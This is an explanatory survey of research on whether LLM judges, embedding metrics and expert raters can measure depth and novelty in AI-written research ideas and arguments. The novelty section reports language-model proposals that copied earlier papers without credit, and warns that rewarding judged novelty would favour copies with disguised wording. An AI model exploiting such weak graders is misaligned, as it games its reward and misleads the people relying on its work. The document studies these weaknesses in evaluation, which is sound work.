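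Ning and colleagues checked their scores against human judgments, but the check could not isolate insight. Seven of the paper's co-authors compared pairs of reports for 210 questions without knowing which system had written them. Their choices agreed closely with the insightfulness scores, with a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, they were choosing the better report overall, based on informativeness, coherence and factual accuracy. The clarity scores matched the same choices even better, with a kappa of 0.89. Across the seven systems in the main test, average clarity and average insightfulness correlate at 0.97, so the judge's two scores may largely measure the same thing.

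Yamada and colleagues used the scores for training. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 20 answers to each of 1,000 questions for clarity and insightfulness, and for factual coverage where possible. The researchers then trained a model to prefer the highest-scoring answers to the lowest. On new questions, the model's insightfulness score rose from 6.5 to 7.5 and its clarity score from 6.7 to 8.2. As with Dynalize, the same judge guided the training and graded the results, so the gains may partly reflect the judge's preferences.

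*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct check. It includes 180 comparisons in which experts judged the insight of clinical systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. Seven judge configurations, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1, matched the experts in 39 to 60% of comparisons, depending on what guidance they received. Written criteria lowered the accuracy of all seven. With criteria, the same seven matched experts about 70% of the time on general research reports. Insight seems to have been harder to judge, though the medical experts may also have disagreed more among themselves.

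Depth may be hard to measure partly because LLM judges lack specialist knowledge. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *DEER* that these judges can miss subtle misreadings and logical leaps that an expert would notice. For each of their 50 tasks, they therefore give the judge a list of points that a good report should contain. Experts wrote the lists from exam questions with known answers, so this method is easiest to apply where there is least doubt about what a deep answer contains.

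Model judges differ widely in how often they agree with experts. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) had experts grade investment reports on four qualities, including analytical depth. On reports from OpenAI's system, GPT-5 agreed with the experts in 75% of comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 45% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 30%.

Stronger judges have agreed more closely with experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, such as importance, novelty and soundness. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with theirs, while the experts' correlation with each other was 0.57. For a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation with experts was 0.43. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), which used ten pairs of AI-written research reports, an LLM judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

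Matching a second expert is a low bar when experts differ this much. Suppose each expert's score is a shared view plus independent noise. If two experts' scores have a correlation of 0.57, a judge that captured the shared view perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.75 with each expert, the square root of 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's 0.59 would then leave room for improvement. Neither study asked experts about depth alone.

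Some published checks give little evidence that a judge's scores are accurate. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read the judge's scores and reasoning and marked them as reasonable 97.5% of the time, but it is easier to approve a score that comes with a plausible argument than to reach the same score independently. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) adjusted the judge's prompts by hand until its scores for 120 reports were close to the experts' scores, but its rankings still matched the human rankings only 61% of the time.

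### Matching an answer to a list of insights

Other benchmarks compare an answer with a list of expected findings instead of asking for an opinion. *InsightEval* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 data tables, each with a goal and ten reference insights. A language model drafted much of this material and people checked it. An agent analyses each table, and two other models score how closely its findings match the list. Recall is the share of the list that the agent found, precision is the share of its findings that match the list, and the Insight F1 score combines the two.

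Ten experts scored a sample of 30 items. Insight F1 was closer to their scores than recall alone was, but it was also higher than recall for every agent. A measure can come closer to experts' scores because it runs higher, without ranking the agents as the experts would.

Tests of this kind also count very ordinary findings as "insights". One entry in InsightBench, the benchmark from which InsightEval grew, was that most hardware incidents involved printers. Zhu and colleagues credit findings outside their list if at least two of three language models judge them correct, but a correct, unlisted finding can still be obvious. They call the value of an insight subjective and their lists incomplete.

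In *DRBench* (2025), an LLM judge agreed with people on more than 91% of 264 insights when deciding whether each one appeared on a reference list. This figure can easily mislead, because it measures how well the judge matches insights to the list, not whether the listed items were insightful.

The best evidence for this approach comes from *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). For each topic, Claude Opus 4.8 built a tree of linked Wikipedia subjects, up to three links from the starting point. Each link became a criterion, which a report meets if it covers the relationship between the two subjects. The breadth score measures how many branches a report covers, and the depth score measures how far it follows them, with less credit for links that come after one it missed. Claude Opus 5 had the highest depth score of the 16 agents, at 62%.

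Three experts rated 72 of the reports for depth from 1 to 10. Within each topic, the rank correlation between their average rating and the depth score was 0.81. This result is better than any for the insightfulness scores, because the experts rated depth as a separate quality.

It still rests on six reports for each of 12 topics, and experts may call a report deep because it is thorough. A chain about the television producer Lew Grade, one of the topics, might lead from him to a company and then to one of its programmes without explaining anything about his career. A report would get no credit for a connection missing from Wikipedia. The scores also depend on which model builds the tree. When Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 rebuild ten cases, Claude Opus 5 remained first on average, but its overall coverage fell from 57% to 40%. The benchmark is useful for checking whether a research agent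 covers a well-documented subject only superficially.

### A question without an answer key

The two mirror answers are a simple test of whether these measures would work on explanations. Counting tokens or changes of direction would hardly separate them. To calculate their logical depth, someone would first have to write out the correct derivation, and would then already know which answer was better. The deep-thinking ratio might favour either one. A list built from an encyclopaedia could easily favour Answer A, because it mentions the law of reflection, virtual images and lateral inversion, which are linked topics.

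An LLM judge with the insightfulness prompt has a better chance, because the prompt rewards reframing and Answer B reframes the question. The judge doesn't need a known answer. Its main weakness is that there is little evidence that judges can do what the prompt requires. Before using such scores as training labels, developers would need to have experts pick the deeper answer in pairs of correct answers that are equally long and clear, then measure how often the judge agrees. The medical comparisons are the closest to that test. The seven judges did poorly on them, though they didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

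## Can novelty be measured?

Novelty should be easier to measure than depth, because the written record partly shows whether an idea has appeared before. Some researchers compute how different a text is from earlier texts, and others ask a language model whether an idea is new.

### Distance from earlier work

One well-known measure is based on how unusual the pairs of journals in a paper's reference list are. If new ideas mostly combine old ones, a paper that cites an unusual pair may contain an unusual combination of ideas. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) credits this measure to Uzzi and colleagues (2013). They generated random citation networks to estimate how often each pair of journals would appear together by chance, then compared this with how often papers actually cite the pair. For example, if a botany journal and an economics journal would appear in the same reference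 list 40 times a year by chance but do so only 5 times, a paper that cites both counts as unusual. Other measures apply the same method to subject keywords, or are based on phrases that no earlier paper used.

Newer measures compare the texts themselves. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The simplest score is then:

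`novelty of a paper = distance to the closest earlier paper`

Each of these measures uses a proxy for the idea. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) argues that cited journals are too coarse to capture what a paper contributes. *Unveiling Novelty Evolution in the field of Library and Information Science* (2026) cautions that new terminology may be only a superficial innovation. Distance also doesn't measure whether a text makes sense. The randomly assembled sentences that Pennycook and colleagues showed to students could easily be far from anything already written.

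Such measures are hard to check because nobody has a list of papers with their true novelty. According to Shibayama (2026), researchers have often relied on weak proxies, such as whether papers by Nobel laureates score higher than other papers. Experts have rated novelty directly, but mostly in narrow domains such as biomedicine.

### What a sensible measure should do

*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) presents a way to test novelty measures without knowing how novel any paper is. Liu and Zhai kept each paper the same and changed the pool of earlier work it was compared with. Any reasonable novelty score should fall when the pool covers more of the paper's content, rise when the pool becomes less relevant, and fall when the pool comes from a later period. They call these requirements axioms, and tested measures against them using 100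 papers from each of ten areas of AI research.

Eight of the tested systems produce a score or verdict. Four of them use embeddings. One measures the distance to the nearest paper, and another measures the density of papers in the neighbourhood. SemNovel measures distances on a simplified map, and FastTextLOF looks for outliers among titles. NovAScore uses a language model to split a paper into separate claims and looks for each claim in the pool. The AI Scientist, an automated research system, has a language model search the literature and give a yes-or-no verdict. RAG-Novelty shows a language model similar papers, then has it give a rating from 1 to 10. AutoResearchClaw, another research system, only matches words.

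The table gives the percentage of tests in which each score moved in the right direction. An unchanged score counted as a failure.

| Measure | Exact copy added | Paraphrase added | Quarter of its claims added | Pool from a distant field | Papers it cites removed | Later papers instead of the newest earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest paper | 100 | 99 | 66 | 100 | 59 | 42 |
| Neighbourhood density | 99 | 97 | 53 | 99 | 79 | 36 |
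| SemNovel | 43 | 40 | 51 | 5 | 43 | 54 |
| FastTextLOF | 52 | 50 | – | 65 | 45 | 50 |
| NovAScore | 73 | 49 | 43 | 46 | 38 | 31 |
| AI Scientist | 70 | 73 | 50 | 89 | 64 | 40 |
| RAG-Novelty | 28 | 26 | 24 | 29 | 23 | 17 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 100 | 60 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The first two measures detect copies and paraphrases almost perfectly. They do much worse when a quarter of a paper's claims already appear in the pool but are scattered over several papers, because no single paper closely resembles the one being scored. Real overlap is often subtler than copying. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer disputed a paper's novelty and named an earlier paper as the reason. Adding the named paper to the pool lowered the nearest-paper score in only 25% of cases. That score changes only if the added paper is closer than every other paper in the pool, and the named paper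 was typically about the eighth closest.

No measure reliably passed the last test. A paper should look less novel beside papers published after it, because they have had time to incorporate its contribution. The nearest-paper measure instead gave it a slightly higher score on average. Liu and Zhai suspect that such measures depend more on when the papers in the pool were published, for instance through changes in vocabulary, than on their ideas.

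RAG-Novelty's low scores are the most instructive because it looked like the best measure on a conventional test. Liu and Zhai took the 100 papers that reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had rated highest for technical novelty and the 100 they had rated lowest. RAG-Novelty's ratings correlated with the reviewers' scores at 0.69, while no other system exceeded 0.18. But the correlation was still 0.68 when Liu and Zhai replaced each paper's summary of similar work with the summary for a random other paper, and it disappeared when they looked only at accepted papers. High novelty scores and acceptance coincided for 93.5% of the 200 papers, so the language model had probably just judged the general quality of the title and abstract. A developer who compared the measures only against reviewers' scores would have chosen RAG-Novelty, even though it usually overlooks an exact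 copy.

OpenNovelty did much better. It has language models write an assessment with cited evidence, so Liu and Zhai checked whether it named the right paper as the source of the claims. In tests on two topics, with 50 papers each, it identified every exact copy, 96 to 100% of paraphrases and 76 to 78% of papers whose claims were scattered over the pool. It flagged none of the 99 unaltered cases. Language models can evidently check claims against a known collection of one or two thousand papers if the procedure makes them compare claims one by one.

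### Asking a judge about research questions

Most developers of systems that generate research ideas rely on an LLM judge to assess how novel the ideas are. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tests such judges on research questions, which are easier to compare than full proposals because comparing them doesn't require judging whether a method would work. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 computer-science papers.

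The researchers reconstructed the question behind each paper, because papers don't always state it. They started with about 200,000 papers from January 2025 to April 2026, kept the most-cited tenth of each subfield, and then dropped any that a journal or conference hadn't published. A language model picked out the earlier works that inspired each paper or competed with it. Other models listed the paper's contributions and the gaps in earlier work that those contributions filled, then wrote the question connecting the two. Human checkers read 50 of the questions and agreed that each source paper addressed its question.

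The authors pursued these questions, but a model worded them after reading the finished paper. That hindsight may make the questions look cleverer than ones someone thought of from the earlier literature alone.

Six language models then read the same earlier works and each wrote five questions of their own. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 for originality, how well it addressed a gap, and non-obviousness. When the judges first scored each question by itself, GPT-5.5's best question averaged 2.08 for non-obviousness and the authors' question averaged 1.55. But ties were common, and both judges put GPT-5.5 ahead in only 27.2% of cases. That share rose to 49.1% when they scored the authors' question alongside the five generated ones.

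These figures compare the best of five questions with a single question from the authors. If all six were equally good and the scores were random, with no ties, the best of the five would beat the authors' question five times in six (83%). Gemini's side-by-side figure for GPT-5.5 was 79.3%, so the extra attempts could explain all of it.

The more informative evidence comes from a blinded check on 50 cases. Two experts compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best one and decided which was less obvious:

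| Evaluator | Chose the authors' question | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Called them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

Choosing the best of five questions can't explain the experts' preference, since that should have helped GPT-5.5. But it may have inflated the judges' figures if the judges' own scores determined which question was best.

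The two experts agreed in 60% of cases. Both usually chose the authors' question, so they would have agreed in about 49% by chance. Expert 2 preferred the authors' question by 28 cases to 19, which could easily be chance. The claim that experts find the authors' questions less obvious therefore depends heavily on Expert 1. The evidence for a gap between people and judges is stronger, because even Expert 2 chose GPT-5.5's question less than half as often as Gemini did.

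The experts said many of the generated questions were narrow, only small variations on one of the background papers. Yet when there was one background paper, an embedding model scored the generated questions as less similar to it (0.55 to 0.60 on average) than the authors' questions (0.61). A second embedding model gave the same ordering. A measure of novelty based on distance from the background papers would therefore have scored the generated questions as more novel.

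The judges agreed with the experts more often about non-obviousness when the researchers had them score narrowness instead, meaning how closely each question was tied to a single paper, dataset or metric. On narrowness, Gemini favoured the authors' question in 82% of the 50 cases and DeepSeek in 90%. These choices matched Expert 1's choices about non-obviousness in 72% of cases for Gemini and 76% for DeepSeek, up from 22% and 28% when the judges assessed non-obviousness themselves. Agreement with Expert 2 rose less, from 40% to 46% for Gemini and from 34% to 50% for DeepSeek.

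However, a rule that always picked the authors' question would have matched Expert 1 in 78% of cases and Expert 2 in 56%, better than either judge. The new criterion reversed the judges' general preference for generated questions, but there is no sign that it helped them identify which questions the experts would find obvious.

The researchers also changed the instructions so that Gemini 3.1 Pro would write broader questions. The new questions were broader and no more closely tied to their sources than the authors' questions were. But when Gemini judged the broader questions, it gave them lower scores for originality and non-obviousness, so training a language model to maximise those scores could push it back towards narrow questions. In a new set of 50 cases, the experts still preferred the authors' questions 62% and 56% of the time, and the judges' scores for narrowness matched the experts'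 choices only 42 to 50% of the time. Narrowness seems to be only part of what the experts disliked.

### How the prompt changes the verdict

A judge's verdict also depends on the wording of the request. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 154 ideas from ICLR 2026 papers. Each paper was in the top tenth of its area by rating, most of its reviewers had praised its originality, and none had disputed it. The researchers paired each idea with a less novel one from the same area. In one set, the less novel idea came from a low-rated, rejected paper whose originality reviewers had disputed. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it in a single attempt without access to the literature.

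The second set assumes that such generated ideas are less novel than those of highly rated papers. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs without knowing where the ideas came from and chose the human idea every time. The best LLM judge had misjudged 25 of those pairs.

With a standard prompt, six judges from the Claude and GPT families picked the right idea in 74 to 84% of the human pairs. On pairs with a generated idea, their accuracy ranged from 40 to 86%. Ties counted as errors.

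The researchers then compared two shorter prompts. The first told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. The second only asked which idea was novel. On pairs with a generated idea, GPT-5.4 scored 93.5% with the first prompt and 40.9% with the second. It changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs, and for each of those pairs at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, even if some of the labels are wrong too.

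In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the best result of any judge, picking the human idea in every pair when the prompt mentioned reviewers. This may not be a test of novelty alone, because mentioning reviewers could lead a judge to look for the idea that resembles a strong conference paper, and all the human ideas in this set came from such papers. That would explain why the prompt hardly changed accuracy when both ideas came from human papers. Rewriting every idea in a common format did not remove the effect, but a specific, well-developed idea would still stand out after rewriting.

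Judges did not improve much with more time to reason or access to related work, two things developers often try. Reducing the reasoning effort lowered accuracy by at most 7 points, and some judges did better with less. Five abstracts of related papers raised accuracy by up to 16 points for some judges and made no difference for others. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, had unlimited web searches but scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the usual five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much. Two specialised novelty checkers did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

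To find out why, Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which adding the abstracts changed GPT-5.4's verdict from correct to wrong. In some, the judge matched each part of a novel combination to a different paper and dismissed the whole as a direct synthesis. In others, it had correctly classified a generated idea as a mixture of familiar parts, but then called it novel because none of the five abstracts covered it completely. The prompt defined novelty in relation to the supplied papers, which probably encouraged both mistakes.

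This instability can reverse a comparison between two systems. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker Claude model, it chose the stronger model's idea in 38% of pairs with one prompt and 67% with another, so a developer could report either result in good faith.

A judge's reasons are little help in deciding which verdict to trust. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) tested language models on a benchmark of research ideas with human novelty ratings. They found that the models' reasoning closely resembled that of human reviewers, but the models' verdicts differed significantly from the human ones.

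### Finding the earlier paper

Judges of novelty can fail even when they fully understand an idea, because novelty depends on all earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, show that experts easily miss a source they aren't looking for. They gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and told them to presume the ideas were copied. The documents were 36 newly generated proposals, four proposals that an earlier study had published as examples, and ten papers from the AI Scientist.

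The experts scored similarity to earlier work from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the proposed method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that much of it came from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm these scores. These authors confirmed a 4 or 5 for 24% of the documents. Counting the cases where the authors could not be reached raises the figure to 36%. None of the documents acknowledged its source.

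One of the copies was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", about estimating how far to trust a language model's answer. Each part of its method corresponded to part of a 2023 paper under a new name. The paper's weighted adjacency matrix, for example, had become a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers in the earlier study had not noticed the copying, probably because they were rating novelty and feasibility instead of looking for a source.

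The experts were told to presume copying, which may have led them to exaggerate it. In four cases, the earlier paper's authors lowered the score by two points or more, and the confirmed figures take this into account. The study also didn't put human proposals through the same search, so it can't show that language models copy more than people do. Its main lesson is that a high novelty rating from an expert doesn't mean the expert has looked for earlier versions of the idea.

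Gupta and Pruthi also tested where automatic detection fails. They had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 published papers as new proposals. When shown a proposal next to its source, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised about 89% of the copies. When they had to find the source with an academic search engine, GPT-4o recognised 68.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 51.3%. In a smaller test, OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers partly by embedding, found none of the 36 sources. Embeddings did far better in Liu and Zhai's test, but there the source was already in a small pool and the test only required the score to fall. Newer models search better, but they still have to find one paper among millions, and that paper may describe the idea in different terms.

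When a search finds no similar work, the idea may be novel or the search may have missed its source. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, describes the resulting asymmetry, in which finding nothing similar supports the verdict "novel", but "not novel" requires a specific earlier paper. Suppose half of 100 ideas are copies and a search finds the source of a copy 60% of the time. It will find nothing for the 50 novel ideas and 20 of the copies, so 29% of the ideas judged novel will be copies. If a developer rewards a language model for ideas judged novel this way, training will favour copies with unfamiliar wording as well as new ideas.

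Carefully comparing a paper with retrieved papers can still be useful. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that breaks the task into steps, as an expert reviewer might. Its conclusions about novelty agreed with reviewers' for 75.3% of 182 conference submissions. But Liu and Zhai showed that reviewers' opinions of a paper's novelty are hard to separate from their opinions of the paper as a whole.

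### New, but worth knowing?

A result can be new and still explain nothing, so even a perfect search of earlier work would not identify which ideas are worth having. A reward for novelty alone would encourage such results. Adding significance to the reward makes it harder to tell whether a high score reflects a new idea or a well-executed familiar one. Significance is also hard to judge in advance, and experts can change their opinion of an idea after someone carries it out.

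The organisers of the largest attempt to predict human judgements of novelty accepted this mixture. Anajama (2026), in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project*, describes a competition in which 30 teams tried to predict how experts would rate recent papers. More than 41,000 experts rated 37,480 papers from all disciplines. The organisers left open what should count as novel, so it could be a theory, a method, a dataset, a discovery or a new combination of existing ideas.

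The winner was LENS, a system from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany that is based on language models. *AI identifies scientific novelty* (2026) explains that LENS reads a paper and some of the works it cites, and reconstructs what researchers knew at the time. It then weighs arguments for and against the paper's novelty and gives a score from 0 to 100. Samuel Kieling, one of its developers, said that for the team, novelty "does not simply mean dissimilarity" and that what matters is the contribution to scientific progress.

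Ben Steyn of the UK Metascience Unit, which co-hosted the competition, concluded that a computer can detect the experts' consensus more reliably than an individual expert. This is the best evidence that expert ratings of novelty contain a pattern a model can learn, even though experts often disagree. But Anajama does not give the size of the correlation, and a system can predict such ratings partly by recognising good papers, as RAG-Novelty did.

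LENS also starts from the works that a paper cites. A copy that doesn't cite its source, like those Gupta and Pruthi found, could therefore go undetected unless the language model had learned about the source in training. This matters more when the score is used for training than when it is used to rank published papers, because training would reward a language model for producing such copies. RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* lists perverse incentives among the risks that the organisers are now examining, before funders begin to use such scores.

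## Can experts supply labels that capture depth?

Experts know their subject, so they should be better than hired raters at telling a deep answer from one that only sounds deep. But their labels can train a reward model only if the experts largely agree, because otherwise there is no shared preference to learn. In the tests of novelty, two experts agreed only 60% of the time about which research question was less obvious.

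Two projects have since tried to collect better labels for work in and around AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. In one, researchers chose between research proposals and at first agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance. In the other, researchers rated philosophical and other conceptual arguments and agreed much more closely.

### Choosing between research proposals

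The first project is a benchmark called *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). It started with 93 research proposals from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. Several rounds of filtering left 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

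Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience then rated the proposals. Four of them read each set of three and gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher). They also recorded their confidence in each set of ratings. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. Baig and colleagues could then check how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair:

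| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

People choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Baig and colleagues attribute the rise from 53% to 68% to combining discussion with the filter for strong confidence, but discussion alone did not help. Among confident researchers, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but these figures come from only 76 and 65 comparisons, so the rise could easily be chance. Less than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion were made with strong confidence, so most of these experts' preferences would have been of little use as training labels.

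The benchmark keeps only the clearest pairs, those in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could answer different questions. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Often no other single researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

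Even 77% is not the highest score a model could reach. Suppose each researcher picks the proposal that researchers in general would favour with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree if both pick it or both miss it:

`agreement = p² + (1 − p)²`

If two researchers agree 77% of the time, each picks the general favourite about 87% of the time. A model that always picked the favourite would therefore match a researcher's labels about 87% of the time, more often than another researcher does.

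### Would more time have helped?

One objection to TASTE is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, which comes to ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens per judgement on average and could not discuss their choices.

Transcripts of the researchers' discussions suggest that more time would have resolved some of their disagreements. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6%, both found its text confusing. In another 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, which rereading a proposal can't settle. Another 21% came from different views of a proposal's importance, tractability or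 novelty, or of how to weigh them.

Claude Fable 5, the best model, scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort setting and 60% at its highest. It improved by the same amount when it had to score the proposals one at a time. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats.

### How the models scored

At maximum effort, the 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. Only Fable 5 beat chance by more than that margin, and even its result could be luck, because the best of 19 models guessing at random on 92 pairs would score about 60% on average. But its score rose steadily with effort, which is some evidence that it wasn't guessing. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

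The models also judged proposals partly by how well they answered the motivating question, although both the models and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' justifications relied on how well they answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions but 60% overall, which implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

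This matters for training because a reward model compares answers to the same prompt. However, 18 pairs is a very small sample, and some of what counts as an error here would be good judgement in ordinary use, where an answer should address the prompt.

The filtering may also have made the task harder for models than for people. Claude Opus 4.6 helped select the proposals, so those with flaws a language model could detect were less likely to remain. This might explain why capable models did so badly, although nobody has tested it.

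Examples of the researchers' choices helped some models but not others. The models' justifications suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. A reward model trained on a few experts' choices could also learn which techniques those experts like, which would help it predict their choices without making it a better judge of research.

### Rating objections to an argument

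The second project is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question as one that has no accessible correct answer and no accepted method for settling it, but that people can make progress on by debating arguments. One example is whether people have free will. Experts disagree about the answers to such questions, so Cooper and colleagues have them rate individual arguments instead.

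Each item pairs a text defending a position with an objection to it, on topics including decision theory, ethics, politics and the risks of AI. The first version had 951 objections. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,461 objections to 560 positions by August 2026.

One of the positions is that an "ought" can be derived from an "is", meaning that a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

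One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Another is that the second premise does, because for the argument to work, it must mean that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. Three experts rated both objections from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | Objection to the first premise | Objection to the second premise |
|---|---|---|---|
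| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims | 0.00–0.10 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | How much of the objection is true | 0.00–0.20 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what it means | 1.00 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 |
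| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0.00–0.05 | 0.95–1.00 |

The first objection fails because the premise only reports what someone believes. "Aunt Dahlia thinks he ought to" is a fact about Aunt Dahlia, whatever her belief is about. Yet the objection sounds right, and Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, gave it an overall score of 0.9 and called it insightful. Both objections are clear, keep to one point and attack something the position depends on, so only a reader who follows the logic can tell which one works.

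The overall rating starts from centrality multiplied by strength, which estimates how much of the position the objection refutes. For example, one text defends approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, partly on the grounds that voters don't have to think strategically. One objection is that they do. Emery Cooper gave this objection 0.50 for centrality, since the text has other arguments, and 0.67 for strength. The product is 0.34, and her overall rating was 0.35.

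That product comes close to the definition of depth used here. Centrality measures whether an objection addresses what the position depends on, and strength measures whether the objection survives examination. But the rubric gives insight little weight, suggesting that insight and good writing together might raise a middling objection from 0.5 to 0.6. A familiar objection that refutes the position can therefore get full marks.

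### LMCA scores and their ceiling

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, explains how the current leaderboard scores a model:

`LMCA score = 100 × correlation(model's overall ratings, experts' average overall ratings)`

The correlation is Pearson's, which is 1 when the model's ratings rise and fall exactly in proportion to the experts' and 0 when there is no linear relationship between them. It doesn't depend on how high a model's ratings are on average, so rating everything 0.2 too high doesn't lower a model's score. This avoids a problem in the 2025 version, where the average overall rating was a little over 0.3 and only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error than a rule that gave every objection the average rating.

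The correlation is a limited measure because it pools objections to all 560 positions. A model could score well by learning which positions generally have weak objections, but a reward model has to rank answers to the same prompt.

Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that noise in expert ratings would limit even an ideal judge to a score of about 85. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72 (0.85 squared) between two experts, compared with 0.57 for the research ideas in *InsightPro*.

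In August 2026, the best LMCA scores were still well below 85, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start approaching the ceiling in about a year. Claude Opus 5's much-quoted score of 73.6 is from the Conceptual Reasoning Index, not LMCA alone. The index gives LMCA a weight of 60% and splits the other 40% equally between a test of whether a model's beliefs are consistent and a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Its estimated ceiling is about 91. The two other tests can add at most 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA.

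### One main rater and a recognisable style

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections. The dataset has 2,140 ratings in total, so fewer than half of the objections can have a second rating. A model that scores well may have learned one careful philosopher's standards, which others may not share.

She also compared her ratings with those of the strongest LLM judges and rechecked the largest disagreements. This catches mistakes only where a model's rating differed from hers. Mistakes she shared with the models would remain, so the procedure may make the models look more accurate than they are. In a smaller test, her first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123 and her rechecked ratings by 0.077. She felt that the second look had helped far more than seeing the models' ratings.

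Style is a more serious concern. Language models wrote about half of the objections in the 2025 version, and these were disproportionately weak. The researchers' own long objections were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could score well just by noticing such differences. Except for some early objections, raters didn't see who had written each one, but they could often tell when a language model had. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to recognise the researchers' prose.

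Sometimes surface and substance also conflict within one objection. Cooper and colleagues describe model-written objections that make a correct point, apparently by accident, and then go on to show no understanding of it. The raters disagreed about how much credit these objections deserved.

### Why did experts agree more about arguments?

Cooper and colleagues argue that it is easier to judge an argument than a conclusion, especially when the rater can see what the argument responds to. After centuries of debate, people still disagree about whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory. But if someone defends it only for cases with finite welfare, both sides can see that an objection about infinite welfare is irrelevant.

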